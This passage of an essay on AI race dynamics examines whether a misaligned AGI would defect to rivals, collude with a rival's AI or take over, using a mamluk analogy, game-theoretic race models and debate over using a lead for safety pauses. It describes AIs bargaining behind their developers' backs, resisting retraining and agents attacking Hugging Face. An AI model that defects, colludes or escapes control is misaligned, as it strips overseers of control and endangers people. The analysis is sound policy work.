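*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that a misaligned AGI would be much more likely to cooperate with people or avoid them than to subjugate or wipe them out. The argument draws on how agents behave when each has power over the others, so it is less reassuring about a system that has become far stronger than everyone else. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, also treats it as an open question whether people would lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it. The answer matters less for the developer than for humanity, because the developer could lose its advantage over its rivals long before people lost control of their own lives.

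If the developer stops the system, premise 3 is false in that instance, but the attempt can still set the developer back. Suppose the developer is six months ahead of its rival and needs eight months to find and correct the fault. It will fall two months behind unless the rival also stops. It might be tempted to treat the attempt as a minor error and carry on, which would preserve the lead but leave the fault uncorrected.

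According to *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical parallels to the dangers of superintelligence, Carthage delayed and reduced the pay of foreign mercenaries who had fought for it against Rome. They rebelled and came close to capturing the city. The revolt failed after several years of war, but in the meantime Rome took Sardinia and Corsica. An AI's failed revolt could likewise benefit a developer's rival, even if the AI never had any dealings with that rival.

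A system that joins the rival does the most damage to its developer's position, because it has information about the developer's networks and weapons. If it sends its own source code abroad, as in Gloor's example, the rival gets what the developer spent years building. But the rival would then depend on a system that it did not train and that had already defected from one government. If the system is strong enough to defeat its developer for the rival, Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to the rival as well.

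Human defectors sometimes bring their new allies a lasting benefit. The same essay describes how Napoleon sent Polish soldiers to crush a slave rebellion in what is now Haiti. Some joined the rebels instead, and the new state later gave them land and citizenship. They had hoped to win freedom for Poland, so they had much in common with the rebels. A misaligned AI might share nothing with a rival government except a temporary interest in weakening the AI's developer.

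A misaligned system might also prefer to bargain with the rival's AI. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, two states race, and their AIs strike a deal without consulting the people who built them. The scenario describes what could happen and is not evidence that it will. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, *AI 2027* predicts a race between the United States and China without endorsing one. It does undermine the hope that two hostile states would automatically keep each other's AIs in check. Whatever else the AIs wanted, neither would want people to be able to retrain it, and each government might believe its own AI was negotiating on its behalf.

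The two AIs might fail to agree, because either could bluff about its strength or break its promises. Goldstein expects the same problems between people and AIs. Inspecting each other's code might help, but nobody knows whether the AIs could learn enough from it. If they did reach a bargain, it would no longer matter which government had been ahead.

### The slave soldiers who took Egypt

The closest historical parallel to a system that serves well and then takes over may be the fall of Egypt's Ayyubid dynasty in the thirteenth century. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* tells the story briefly. The essay was written with extensive AI help, so its details need checking against historians' work, but the outline is well known. The Ayyubid sultans bought boys from the steppe, most of them Turkish, converted them to Islam and trained them as elite cavalry. These soldiers, called mamluks, were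 far from their families and had no power base outside the court, which was supposed to make them loyal.

For a time it worked, and the mamluks helped to defeat Crusader armies. Then Sultan al-Salih Ayyub died during a war, when mamluk officers controlled the main field army, the forts and the treasury. They first manipulated the succession, then removed the dynasty, and former slaves became sultans.

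The mamluk takeover fits premises 3 and 4 well. The soldiers who could defeat the sultan's enemies could also defeat his family. Egypt kept its military strength, but the soldiers now controlled it, and the dynasty no longer benefited from their service. The mamluks didn't need to become stronger to take over, because they already had the means and the sultan's death gave them an opportunity. A developer that only watches for increases in its system's abilities could miss a similar danger during a change of government or a war.

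Once the mamluks ruled Egypt, they lived on its people's taxes and harvests, so they had to keep the country running. But an AI that controlled its own factories and power stations might not need people at all, so its takeover could be much worse for them than a change of dynasty.

AI developers have some advantages that the sultans lacked. They can do something like read a system's private reasoning, put a thousand copies of it through invented crises and retrain every copy in a week, though not reliably. Al-Salih could do none of this with his officers. But the sultans could at least understand what ambitious soldiers were likely to want, whereas a developer may have no idea what its system wants, which makes it harder to know what to offer or where to expect trouble.

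We also can't estimate from a collection of revolts how often armed servants revolt, because nobody would include the ones who stayed loyal. Not all of the essay's examples end like the Ayyubids. The Ottoman sultans recruited their Janissaries in a similar way, taking boys from Christian families in the Balkans, and had a disciplined infantry for generations. The Janissaries later killed one sultan and blocked military reforms under another, but in 1826 Mahmud II destroyed the corps and his dynasty survived. He had other forces to use against them, whereas a developer that had handed its research, security and weapons to a single system might have none.

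## How the risk of defection changes the value of winning a race

Whether a state should race with a system that may defect also depends on what its rival does, so looking at the winner alone can't settle premise 5. Since 2013, researchers have built several small mathematical models that include both sides. In each, they assume a risk that the AI will turn on its developer, rather than estimating it, and work out how self-interested competitors would respond.

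### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

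Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, enmity and μ are both 1, and nobody knows how able anyone is. If both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, a team that drops to 0.49 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 on average and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.005. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and those wins are now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams chose a higher level, either would gain by lowering its own slightly.

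The table below shows the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas with μ set at 2. Ability matters more at this value than it did in the example.

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
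| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Hostility between teams makes them reckless because it widens the gap between winning and losing. Adding teams usually makes them more reckless too, since a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by making its own victory more dangerous. But when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

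In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, two hostile teams take full precautions if they know nothing about either team's ability. If they learn each other's ability, the risk rises to 42%, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers at the time were close to the first case, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers now compare their systems on public tests, which brings them closer to the riskier cases.

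The model explains why a race makes loss of control more likely. It is less useful for assessing premise 5, because every team in the model has to take part and can only choose how careful to be.

### Two descriptions of the same race

Suppose instead that two states each choose whether to race or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, while in a trust dilemma it is better only if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing and turn it into a trust dilemma in three steps. The table shows the payoffs to one state, A, at each step, along with those from Katzke and Futerman. The rival's payoffs mirror A's.

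| | Both hold back | A races alone | Both race | A holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advocates' prisoner's dilemma** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **After counting the dangers of a race** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **After doubting that the winner would dominate** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **After counting the benefits of cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma** | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

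Katzke and Futerman give two numbers for each outcome without saying whose comes first. By convention, the first belongs to the player who chooses the row. On that reading, each state would do better by holding back, no matter what the other does, so there would be no dilemma. The figures above are instead based on the first number belonging to the player who chooses the column, which fits their description of the game.

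In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sequence, the dangers of a race lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, but each state still does better by racing, so the kind of game stays the same. This is partly because they subtract the dangers only when both states race, although a lone racer could also lose control of its system. Subtracting them in both cases would have produced the trust dilemma earlier in the sequence. They ask readers to consider only the order of the numbers, and they set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

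A state in a trust dilemma has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, restraint is the better choice if that chance is above 1 in 9, and with the last of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's matrices, if it is above 1 in 3. These thresholds are no more reliable than the invented payoffs behind them. But as in Salib and Goldstein's game between people and AIs, larger gains from peace reduce the trust required. Katzke and Futerman's low payoff for racing reflects the danger of war and a coup as well as loss of control, so their game does not isolate the effect of defection.

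### Accepting one risk to avoid another

A state can rationally race to build a system that might escape its control, and Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A state that cares above all about its own survival regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead and accepts a 10% chance of the worst outcome instead of 20%.

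The example depends on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control of its system. If the United States held back, there would be a 2% chance of an uncontrolled system and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. The United States should then hold back if it considers loss of control more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme version of this view. When he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind.

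The 20% also depends partly on what the United States does. If China would prefer not to build superintelligence as long as nobody else did, a credible American promise not to build it could bring China's chance of doing so below 10%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a rival more likely to build it, because it persuades the rival that restraint is hopeless. They take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, since they think no state could be certain of that.

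### How likely and how costly a disaster has to be

Some people think states could agree to stop racing only if disaster were very likely. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes one of them, Hunter Ash, who argues that countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building an AGI and using it are the same act. A state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival succeeded, so he thinks the chance of disaster would have to be well above 50% before deterrence could work.

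The threshold can be much lower. Suppose that winning with a controlled system is worth 1, losing control is worth −D, and nothing changes if neither side builds. If q is the chance of losing control, a state that builds while its rival holds back can expect (1 − q) − qD. This is negative, so the state should hold back too, when

q > 1 / (1 + D)

Ash's 50% threshold is correct only if a disaster would be exactly as bad as winning would be good. If a disaster would be nine times as bad, a 10% risk is enough to cancel the expected benefit of winning, and if it would be 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough.

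The formula leaves out how bad losing the race would be, because a state that trusts its rival to hold back does not expect to lose. But the worse defeat would be, the more trust the state needs before it holds back. If q is 20%, D is 9, and defeat is as bad as victory is good, restraint is the better choice when the rival is at least 44% likely to hold back. If defeat is three times as bad as victory is good, the rival must be at least 62% likely to hold back. People who fear a rival's victory therefore have a reason to demand better assurances, but the game is still a trust dilemma.

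A report from RAND, an American research organisation, reaches a similar condition by a different route. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If either country rushes, both pay a cost c, which covers misuse and war as well as loss of control. A careful country facing one that rushes has a probability x of coming first, which is less than a half. By rushing while its rival is careful, a country therefore gains

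(0.5 − x)(A − B)

and pays c. If the gain is larger than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, despite the harm to both. If c is larger, mutual caution is stable as well as mutual rushing. For example, suppose that coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating one that rushes. The gain is then 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so mutual caution is stable if c is above 2.4.

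A more powerful system increases both the prize for winning, A − B, which advocates of racing usually emphasise, and the harm from losing control. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the harm as independent, and acknowledge that a link between them could change the result. If both doubled, the gain and the harm from rushing would double too, and the players' best choices would not change. A bigger prize strengthens the case for racing only if it grows faster than the harm.

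In this model, c is the same whether one country rushes or both do. A country whose rival is rushing therefore cannot reduce the danger by being careful, so it should rush too, however large c is. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that accumulating risks, including misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

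### Roussel's thresholds

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a purely self-interested state would pause anyway. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute and a third is Dung, so the paper is not independent of the campaign or of the matrices above. It has not yet gone through peer review, but its appendix gives all the equations, so anyone can check the results.

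Two states each choose to race or pause, and each wants to maximise its expected utility:

P(win)[s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose)[s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

The state's chance of keeping control of its system if it wins is s, and its rival's is s′. Winning and keeping control is worth 1. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. If the rival wins and keeps control, the state gets 1 − W, which is nothing when W is 1. C is the harm from an uncontrolled AI, which falls on both states whoever built it. A state that pauses is sure to keep control if it wins (s = 1), while a state that races has a 15% risk of losing it (s = 0.85).

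The 15% is a reasonable reading of varied opinions, though no survey produced it. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. They also cite an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, and note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. They acknowledge that the surveys are very uncertain. The larger problem is that these are estimates of how dangerous AI is overall, while the model's input should be the extra risk that comes from racing.

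A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in capability, Δ, and on the uncertainty, σ:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Racing against a state that has paused is worth as much as an extra lead of 0.15. The smaller σ is, the more a given lead matters, because σ measures how much the result depends on luck. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but that doesn't fit their formula, in which somebody always wins.

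Suppose that the rivals are equal, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. The equations then give the following chances for one state, A.

| | A wins and keeps control | Either side loses control |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 50.0% | 0% |
| **A races alone** | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| **Both race** | 42.5% | 15.0% |
| **A pauses alone** | 18.2% | 12.3% |

If the rival pauses, racing raises A's chance of a safe victory by 19.5 percentage points but adds a 12.3-point risk of disaster. Racing is not worthwhile if C is above about 1.6, so neither side would then want to break a mutual pause. If the rival races, pausing does much less good because the rival will probably win anyway. Pausing then lowers the risk of disaster by only 2.74 points and A's chance of a safe victory by 24.3 points, so pausing alone is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9.

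These figures come from two general formulas. A mutual pause is stable when, for each state,

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

and pausing alone pays when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1

where s is the racer's 0.85, B is (1 − s)/σ, and P is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. For equal rivals, P is 0.5.

| | Mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing alone pays if C is above |
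|---|---|---|
| **W = 1, σ = 0.1** | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| **W = 0.7, σ = 0.1** | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| **W = 1, σ = 0.2** | 0.76 | 2.16 |

If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, both thresholds fall because losing is less bad. Greater uncertainty has a larger effect on the decision to pause alone. When luck matters more, racing adds less to a state's chance of winning, and a state that pauses has a better chance of coming first with a safe system.

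The thresholds separate the weak and strong versions of premise 5. The weak version holds because winning a race is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is always less than the 1 that a safe victory is worth. Once C is above about 5.7, winning has negative value. But if C is between 5.7 and 8.9 and the rival is racing, a state still does better by racing too. It expects to be worse off even if it wins, but it would rather have some chance of a safe victory than leave the rival to take the same risk. The strong version, that restraint is better than victory, therefore depends on whether the other side also holds back.

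The trust required falls quickly as C rises. In the original case, with equal rivals, a W of 1 and a σ of 0.1, a state should pause at a C of 2 only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause. At a C of 3 the figure is 48%, and at a C of 5 it is 20%. A government has good reason to seek a deal only if it thinks loss of control would be much worse than defeat, though not necessarily infinitely bad.

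#### When one side is ahead

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible situations into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause out of self-interest. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, they face the trust dilemma described above. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the trailing state races, hoping to overtake it.

Suppose that σ is 0.1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, so that it would win 88% of the time if both states paused. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader prefers to pause even if its rival races. The rival races, because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader can't remove the danger by pausing, since a disaster follows if the less careful rival wins and loses control. The overall risk of disaster is about 6%.

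An agreement can be harder to keep when one state has a narrow lead than when the states are exactly tied. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, a mutual pause between equal rivals is stable only when C is above 1.6. If one state is 0.1 ahead, C must be above 2.8, because the weaker state has less to lose by gambling. This differs slightly from their statement that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the states are neck and neck.

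#### How much depends on the assumptions

The model uses the 15% figure both as the risk of losing control and to set how much speed a racer gains, because a state can go faster only by giving up safety. For equal rivals, raising the figure from 5% to 30% lowers the threshold for a mutual pause from about 2.9 to about 0.6 and raises the threshold for pausing alone from about 5.2 to about 21. A more dangerous race therefore makes a mutual pause easier to keep, but it also leaves a state that pauses alone with less than a 5% chance of winning, so its caution protects almost nobody. This result could change if a state could race faster without running a proportionally higher risk.

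The word "pause" is also misleading, because when both states pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence, wins and faces no risk of losing control. The model therefore compares reckless development with perfectly safe development. If careful development carried a 5% risk, and racing gained correspondingly less speed, the threshold for a stable agreement would rise from 1.6 to about 2. A moratorium under which nobody builds the system is closer to the game in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

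Roussel and colleagues say that their model differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, who give a disaster a value of 0, by allowing C to exceed the value of winning. This is mostly a difference of scale, because C and W affect the thresholds only through the ratio W/(1 + C), which is equivalent to enmity in the older model. A C of 1.59 with a W of 1 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.39. The new element is the choice between two fixed policies, which makes it possible to ask when a pause would last.

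The paper also argues that governments increasingly believe C is high. It cites the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed later that year, the creation of national AI safety institutes, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. These events show that concern about AI became respectable, but a government can sign a declaration and open an institute without being willing to lose a race. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

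### What the models leave out

#### Different beliefs about the risk

These models assume that both sides agree on how likely and how costly a disaster would be, but real governments may disagree. Suppose that, in the original case, one state puts C at 5 and the other puts it at 1. The second will race even if the first pauses. The first knows this and races as well, because pausing alone is worthwhile only if C reaches 8.9. One sceptical government can therefore draw a worried one into the race. Persuading the sceptical government that the danger is real may do more to prevent a race than making the worried one more afraid.

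#### Repeated moves

Because states make choices repeatedly, Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds. AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. They consider an agreement in which both countries are careful until one rushes, after which both rush in every later round.

In the earlier example, the gain from rushing is 2.4, so if c is 1, a country does better by rushing in a single round. Now suppose that each country gets 1 per round if both are careful, 0.8 if both rush, and 1.2 if it rushes alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 2.2 more than breaking it, because a cheater will probably face many rounds of retaliation. If the chance is 70%, breaking the agreement is worth 0.7 more. The threat of retaliation is therefore weakest just before AGI arrives,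 when cheating could do the most harm. An agreement that depends on retaliation has to lead to a stronger arrangement before then.

Roussel and colleagues expect a similar pattern in a race with several stages, with a state pausing until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival. They also note that a loser might go on to build its own system. In a comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author adds that if a loser's misaligned system could still cause a disaster, and the risk was high enough, each side might prefer to hold back regardless of what the other did.

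#### Leaders and their countries

A leader may value the outcomes differently from the country as a whole. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year cycle of American presidential elections, which rewards policies that look good quickly. Suppose a country puts C at 6, but its president counts only the quarter of C that might fall within one term. The president then acts as if C were 1.5, just below the 1.59 needed for a stable agreement between equals, and so races even if the rival has paused.

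Leaders may also have more to gain. A reader of the forum post pointed out that superintelligence might cure ageing, so building it quickly could let someone who would otherwise die live for a very long time. The author doubted that government officials were thinking this way but thought the heads of AI companies might be. In a country where one person can decide to race, that person's payoffs matter more to the decision than the nation's.

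#### Checking and enforcing an agreement

In a trust dilemma, verification changes what each side believes about the other but not the payoffs, so it can't sustain an agreement if both sides would rather cheat. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to threaten the inspected country's security. Katzke and Futerman think arms control would be easier for superintelligence than for AI in general, because superintelligence would require enormous data centres that a rival could observe from outside. States could also keep those centres separate from the computers that run their military AI, so inspectors would learn less. Verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many small sites, or if better algorithms made the largest sites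 unnecessary.

Inspections could also encourage risk-taking by revealing how capable each rival is. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams usually take more risks when they know each other's ability. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect that a pause would be easier to sustain if states were less sure who was ahead. Abraham and colleagues cite Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's 2024 article *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* on how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. An ideal inspection would therefore show whether a state was keeping the agreement without revealing how quickly it could win if it broke it.

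Enforcement changes the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement would need little enforcement, since neither side would want to cheat if it trusted the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement might have to be very strong, and they see few concrete proposals for achieving that. As an alternative, they consider a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states threaten to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. The threat would lower the value of racing and might buy time. But algorithms would keep improving without large data centres, and if the centres became too secure for cyberattacks, only missiles could make the threat credible.

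## Whether a lead can be spent on safety

People who want to win the race have a good reply to the argument so far. They can accept that an advanced AI might turn on its developer, and conclude that the most careful developer should build it first, because otherwise a careless one will. A careful developer with a lead can also slow down when its system becomes dangerous, work on making it safe, and still finish first. On this view, safety work is the best use of the time a lead provides.

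### The case for being first

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a large enough lead over China would give the United States time for safety work. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve one another very quickly, in an "intelligence explosion". Keeping control during this period may require the developer to pause for six months, or to move a large share of its computing power from capabilities to alignment research. A two-year lead would leave time for that, but with a two-month lead, he thinks the United States would almost certainly rush ahead for fear of China's own intelligence explosion. He therefore wants democracies to build a healthy lead and give up parts of it when safety requires. He considers a safety treaty fanciful, because a country that broke it could too easily gain a decisive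 advantage. He would instead have the United States use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has held a milder version. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he put more weight on care and called on the industry to slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm that was more capable than those agents, but no more misaligned, could take over the entire internet. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger.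 He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

Amodei would let a slowdown within democracies last no longer than the lead American companies have over authoritarian states, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if it did. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, quotes the central passage where he sets this limit. He therefore wants to keep that lead as large as possible. The Indian Express lists his methods in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*: restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

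Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as prioritizing two things: avoiding anything that slows your own development, and slowing your competitors' development. Amodei has given up the first priority but kept the second. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he denies that Anthropic's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wants the company to set an example that others have to match to attract staff and customers. He admits that the example works better if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

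### What racing does to the odds

In this invented example, a careful developer has one rival. If the developer works at its own pace, it has an 80% chance of controlling the AI it builds and a 40% chance of finishing first. If it races, its chance of control falls to 60%, but its chance of finishing first rises to 70%. The table shows the results for a rival that would have a 50% chance of controlling its own system, and for a more reckless one with a 20% chance.

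| | Developer wins and keeps control | Rival wins and keeps control | Someone controls the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own pace, rival at 50%** | 32% | 30% | 62% |
| **Racing, rival at 50%** | 42% | 15% | 57% |
| **Own pace, rival at 20%** | 32% | 12% | 44% |
| **Racing, rival at 20%** | 42% | 6% | 48% |

Racing makes the world more dangerous if the rival has a 50% chance of keeping control, and safer if the rival has a 20% chance. The break-even point is a one in three chance. A rival at 50% is more likely to lose control than the developer, even if the developer races, but racing against that rival still does harm. Showing that a rival is less careful is therefore not enough to justify racing on safety grounds.

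In both cases, racing raises the developer's own chance of a controlled win from 32% to 42%. A developer that cares only about that chance will race whatever the rival is like. A developer that places zero value on an uncontrolled AI should hold back against the rival at 50% only if it considers that rival's controlled win at least two-thirds as good as its own.

Racing may also make the rival more reckless. If racing lowered the rival's chance of control from 20% to 10%, the chance that the winner controls its AI would be 45% instead of 48%, barely better than the 44% without racing. Developers may also misjudge each other. Suppose two equally careful developers each have an 80% chance of control at their own pace and 60% when racing, but each believes the other has only a 20% chance. Both then race because they think it is safer, and the chance that the winner controls its AI falls from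 80% to 60%.

These figures leave out the slowdown that Aschenbrenner and Amodei have in mind. A developer that raced to the front and then slowed down in time might have a 70% chance of winning and an 80% chance of controlling its AI if it won. If the rival would have a 50% chance of control after winning, the overall chance that someone controls the AI would be 71%, which is better than either racing throughout or never racing. Even if slowing down cut the developer's chance of winning to 50%, the overall chance of control would be 65%, still above the 62% from keeping to its own pace. But in that case, racing now in order to slow down later is the better plan only if the developer is at least 63% likely to go through with the slowdown.

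### How much time there is to spend

Most estimates put American AI between six and nine months ahead of China's. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI czar, as putting it at six to nine months.

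A lead of this size would just about cover Aschenbrenner's six-month stop, but not Amodei's year or two. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States probably can't do it without an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. The three disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control a superintelligence. Nobody knows, so a lead of a few months may not be enough.

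These estimates compare countries, but an American company that stopped alone could be overtaken by another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. Amodei therefore wants companies in democracies to agree on common limits, though he says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

The lead may also last longer than estimated, because Chinese companies gain speed by following American ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies make up about half of that through distillation. If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese companies would have less to copy. In a hypothetical case, if a follower were seven months behind and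 moved at half speed without new models to copy, it would need 14 months to catch up with a leader that stood still. ChinaTalk concludes that delaying releases would probably preserve the American lead, and that limits on computing power would use up part of it but probably not all.

Delaying releases does little to prevent defection. A company can keep building more capable models and using them internally, and a system can defect without being released. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model.

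Limiting the computing power that companies use for research would slow AI development. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought argues that the United States could do this and stay ahead. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China overall, and that a leading American company with 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast. This implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. If so, the American company could give up half of its research computing and still work about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese one.

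But this limit is weak for the same reason that it sacrifices little progress. Research speed scales with the square root of computing power, so halving the computing power a company uses for research would slow that research by only about 30%. Most of the benefit would have to come from what the company did with the other half, which Parrack suggests using for safety and security.

Ordinary precautions use up far less of a lead than a six-month pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, while America has a tenfold advantage in computing power. The estimate is a good answer to anyone who opposes all safety rules because of China, but those demands don't include a six-month pause.

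### Theft and sabotage

Aschenbrenner agrees that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. In 2024, he thought China could infiltrate American AI companies with almost no difficulty. If China stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion and get through it faster than the United States by taking fewer precautions. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could steal most of it overnight.

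Parrack answers that slowing down would give companies time to improve their security. However, a company that stops before its models are secure takes a large risk. If a rival steals the model on the first day of a six-month stop and carries on at full speed, the rival will be six months ahead when the company starts again. The company would therefore have to secure its models first, which would take some of the time it wanted for alignment.

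Copying a model through distillation is slower than stealing it, but already common. ChinaTalk describes a campaign, made public in September 2026, in which the Chinese company Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with an American company's models, focusing on software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them.

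A rival could also carry out the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to threaten. Slowing down shortly before reaching superintelligence would give the rival more time to do this. Suppose a project needs five months to get from automated research to superintelligence, and each month brings a 5% chance of crippling sabotage. The total chance of crippling sabotage is about 23%. Pausing for six months partway through raises it to about 43%.

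The rival has more reason to attack if it believes Aschenbrenner, who thinks that with a lead of a couple of years, the United States could probably destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they were used. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that states which expect AGI to bring such dominance have an incentive to go to war to prevent it, especially if the leader can't credibly promise not to dominate them. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

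The leader could give its rival less reason to attack by telling the rival that it had stopped work and letting the rival check. But this would go partway toward the kind of agreement that Aschenbrenner considers fanciful, and the leader might do better to seek such an agreement before the critical point.

### Stopping in the middle of an explosion

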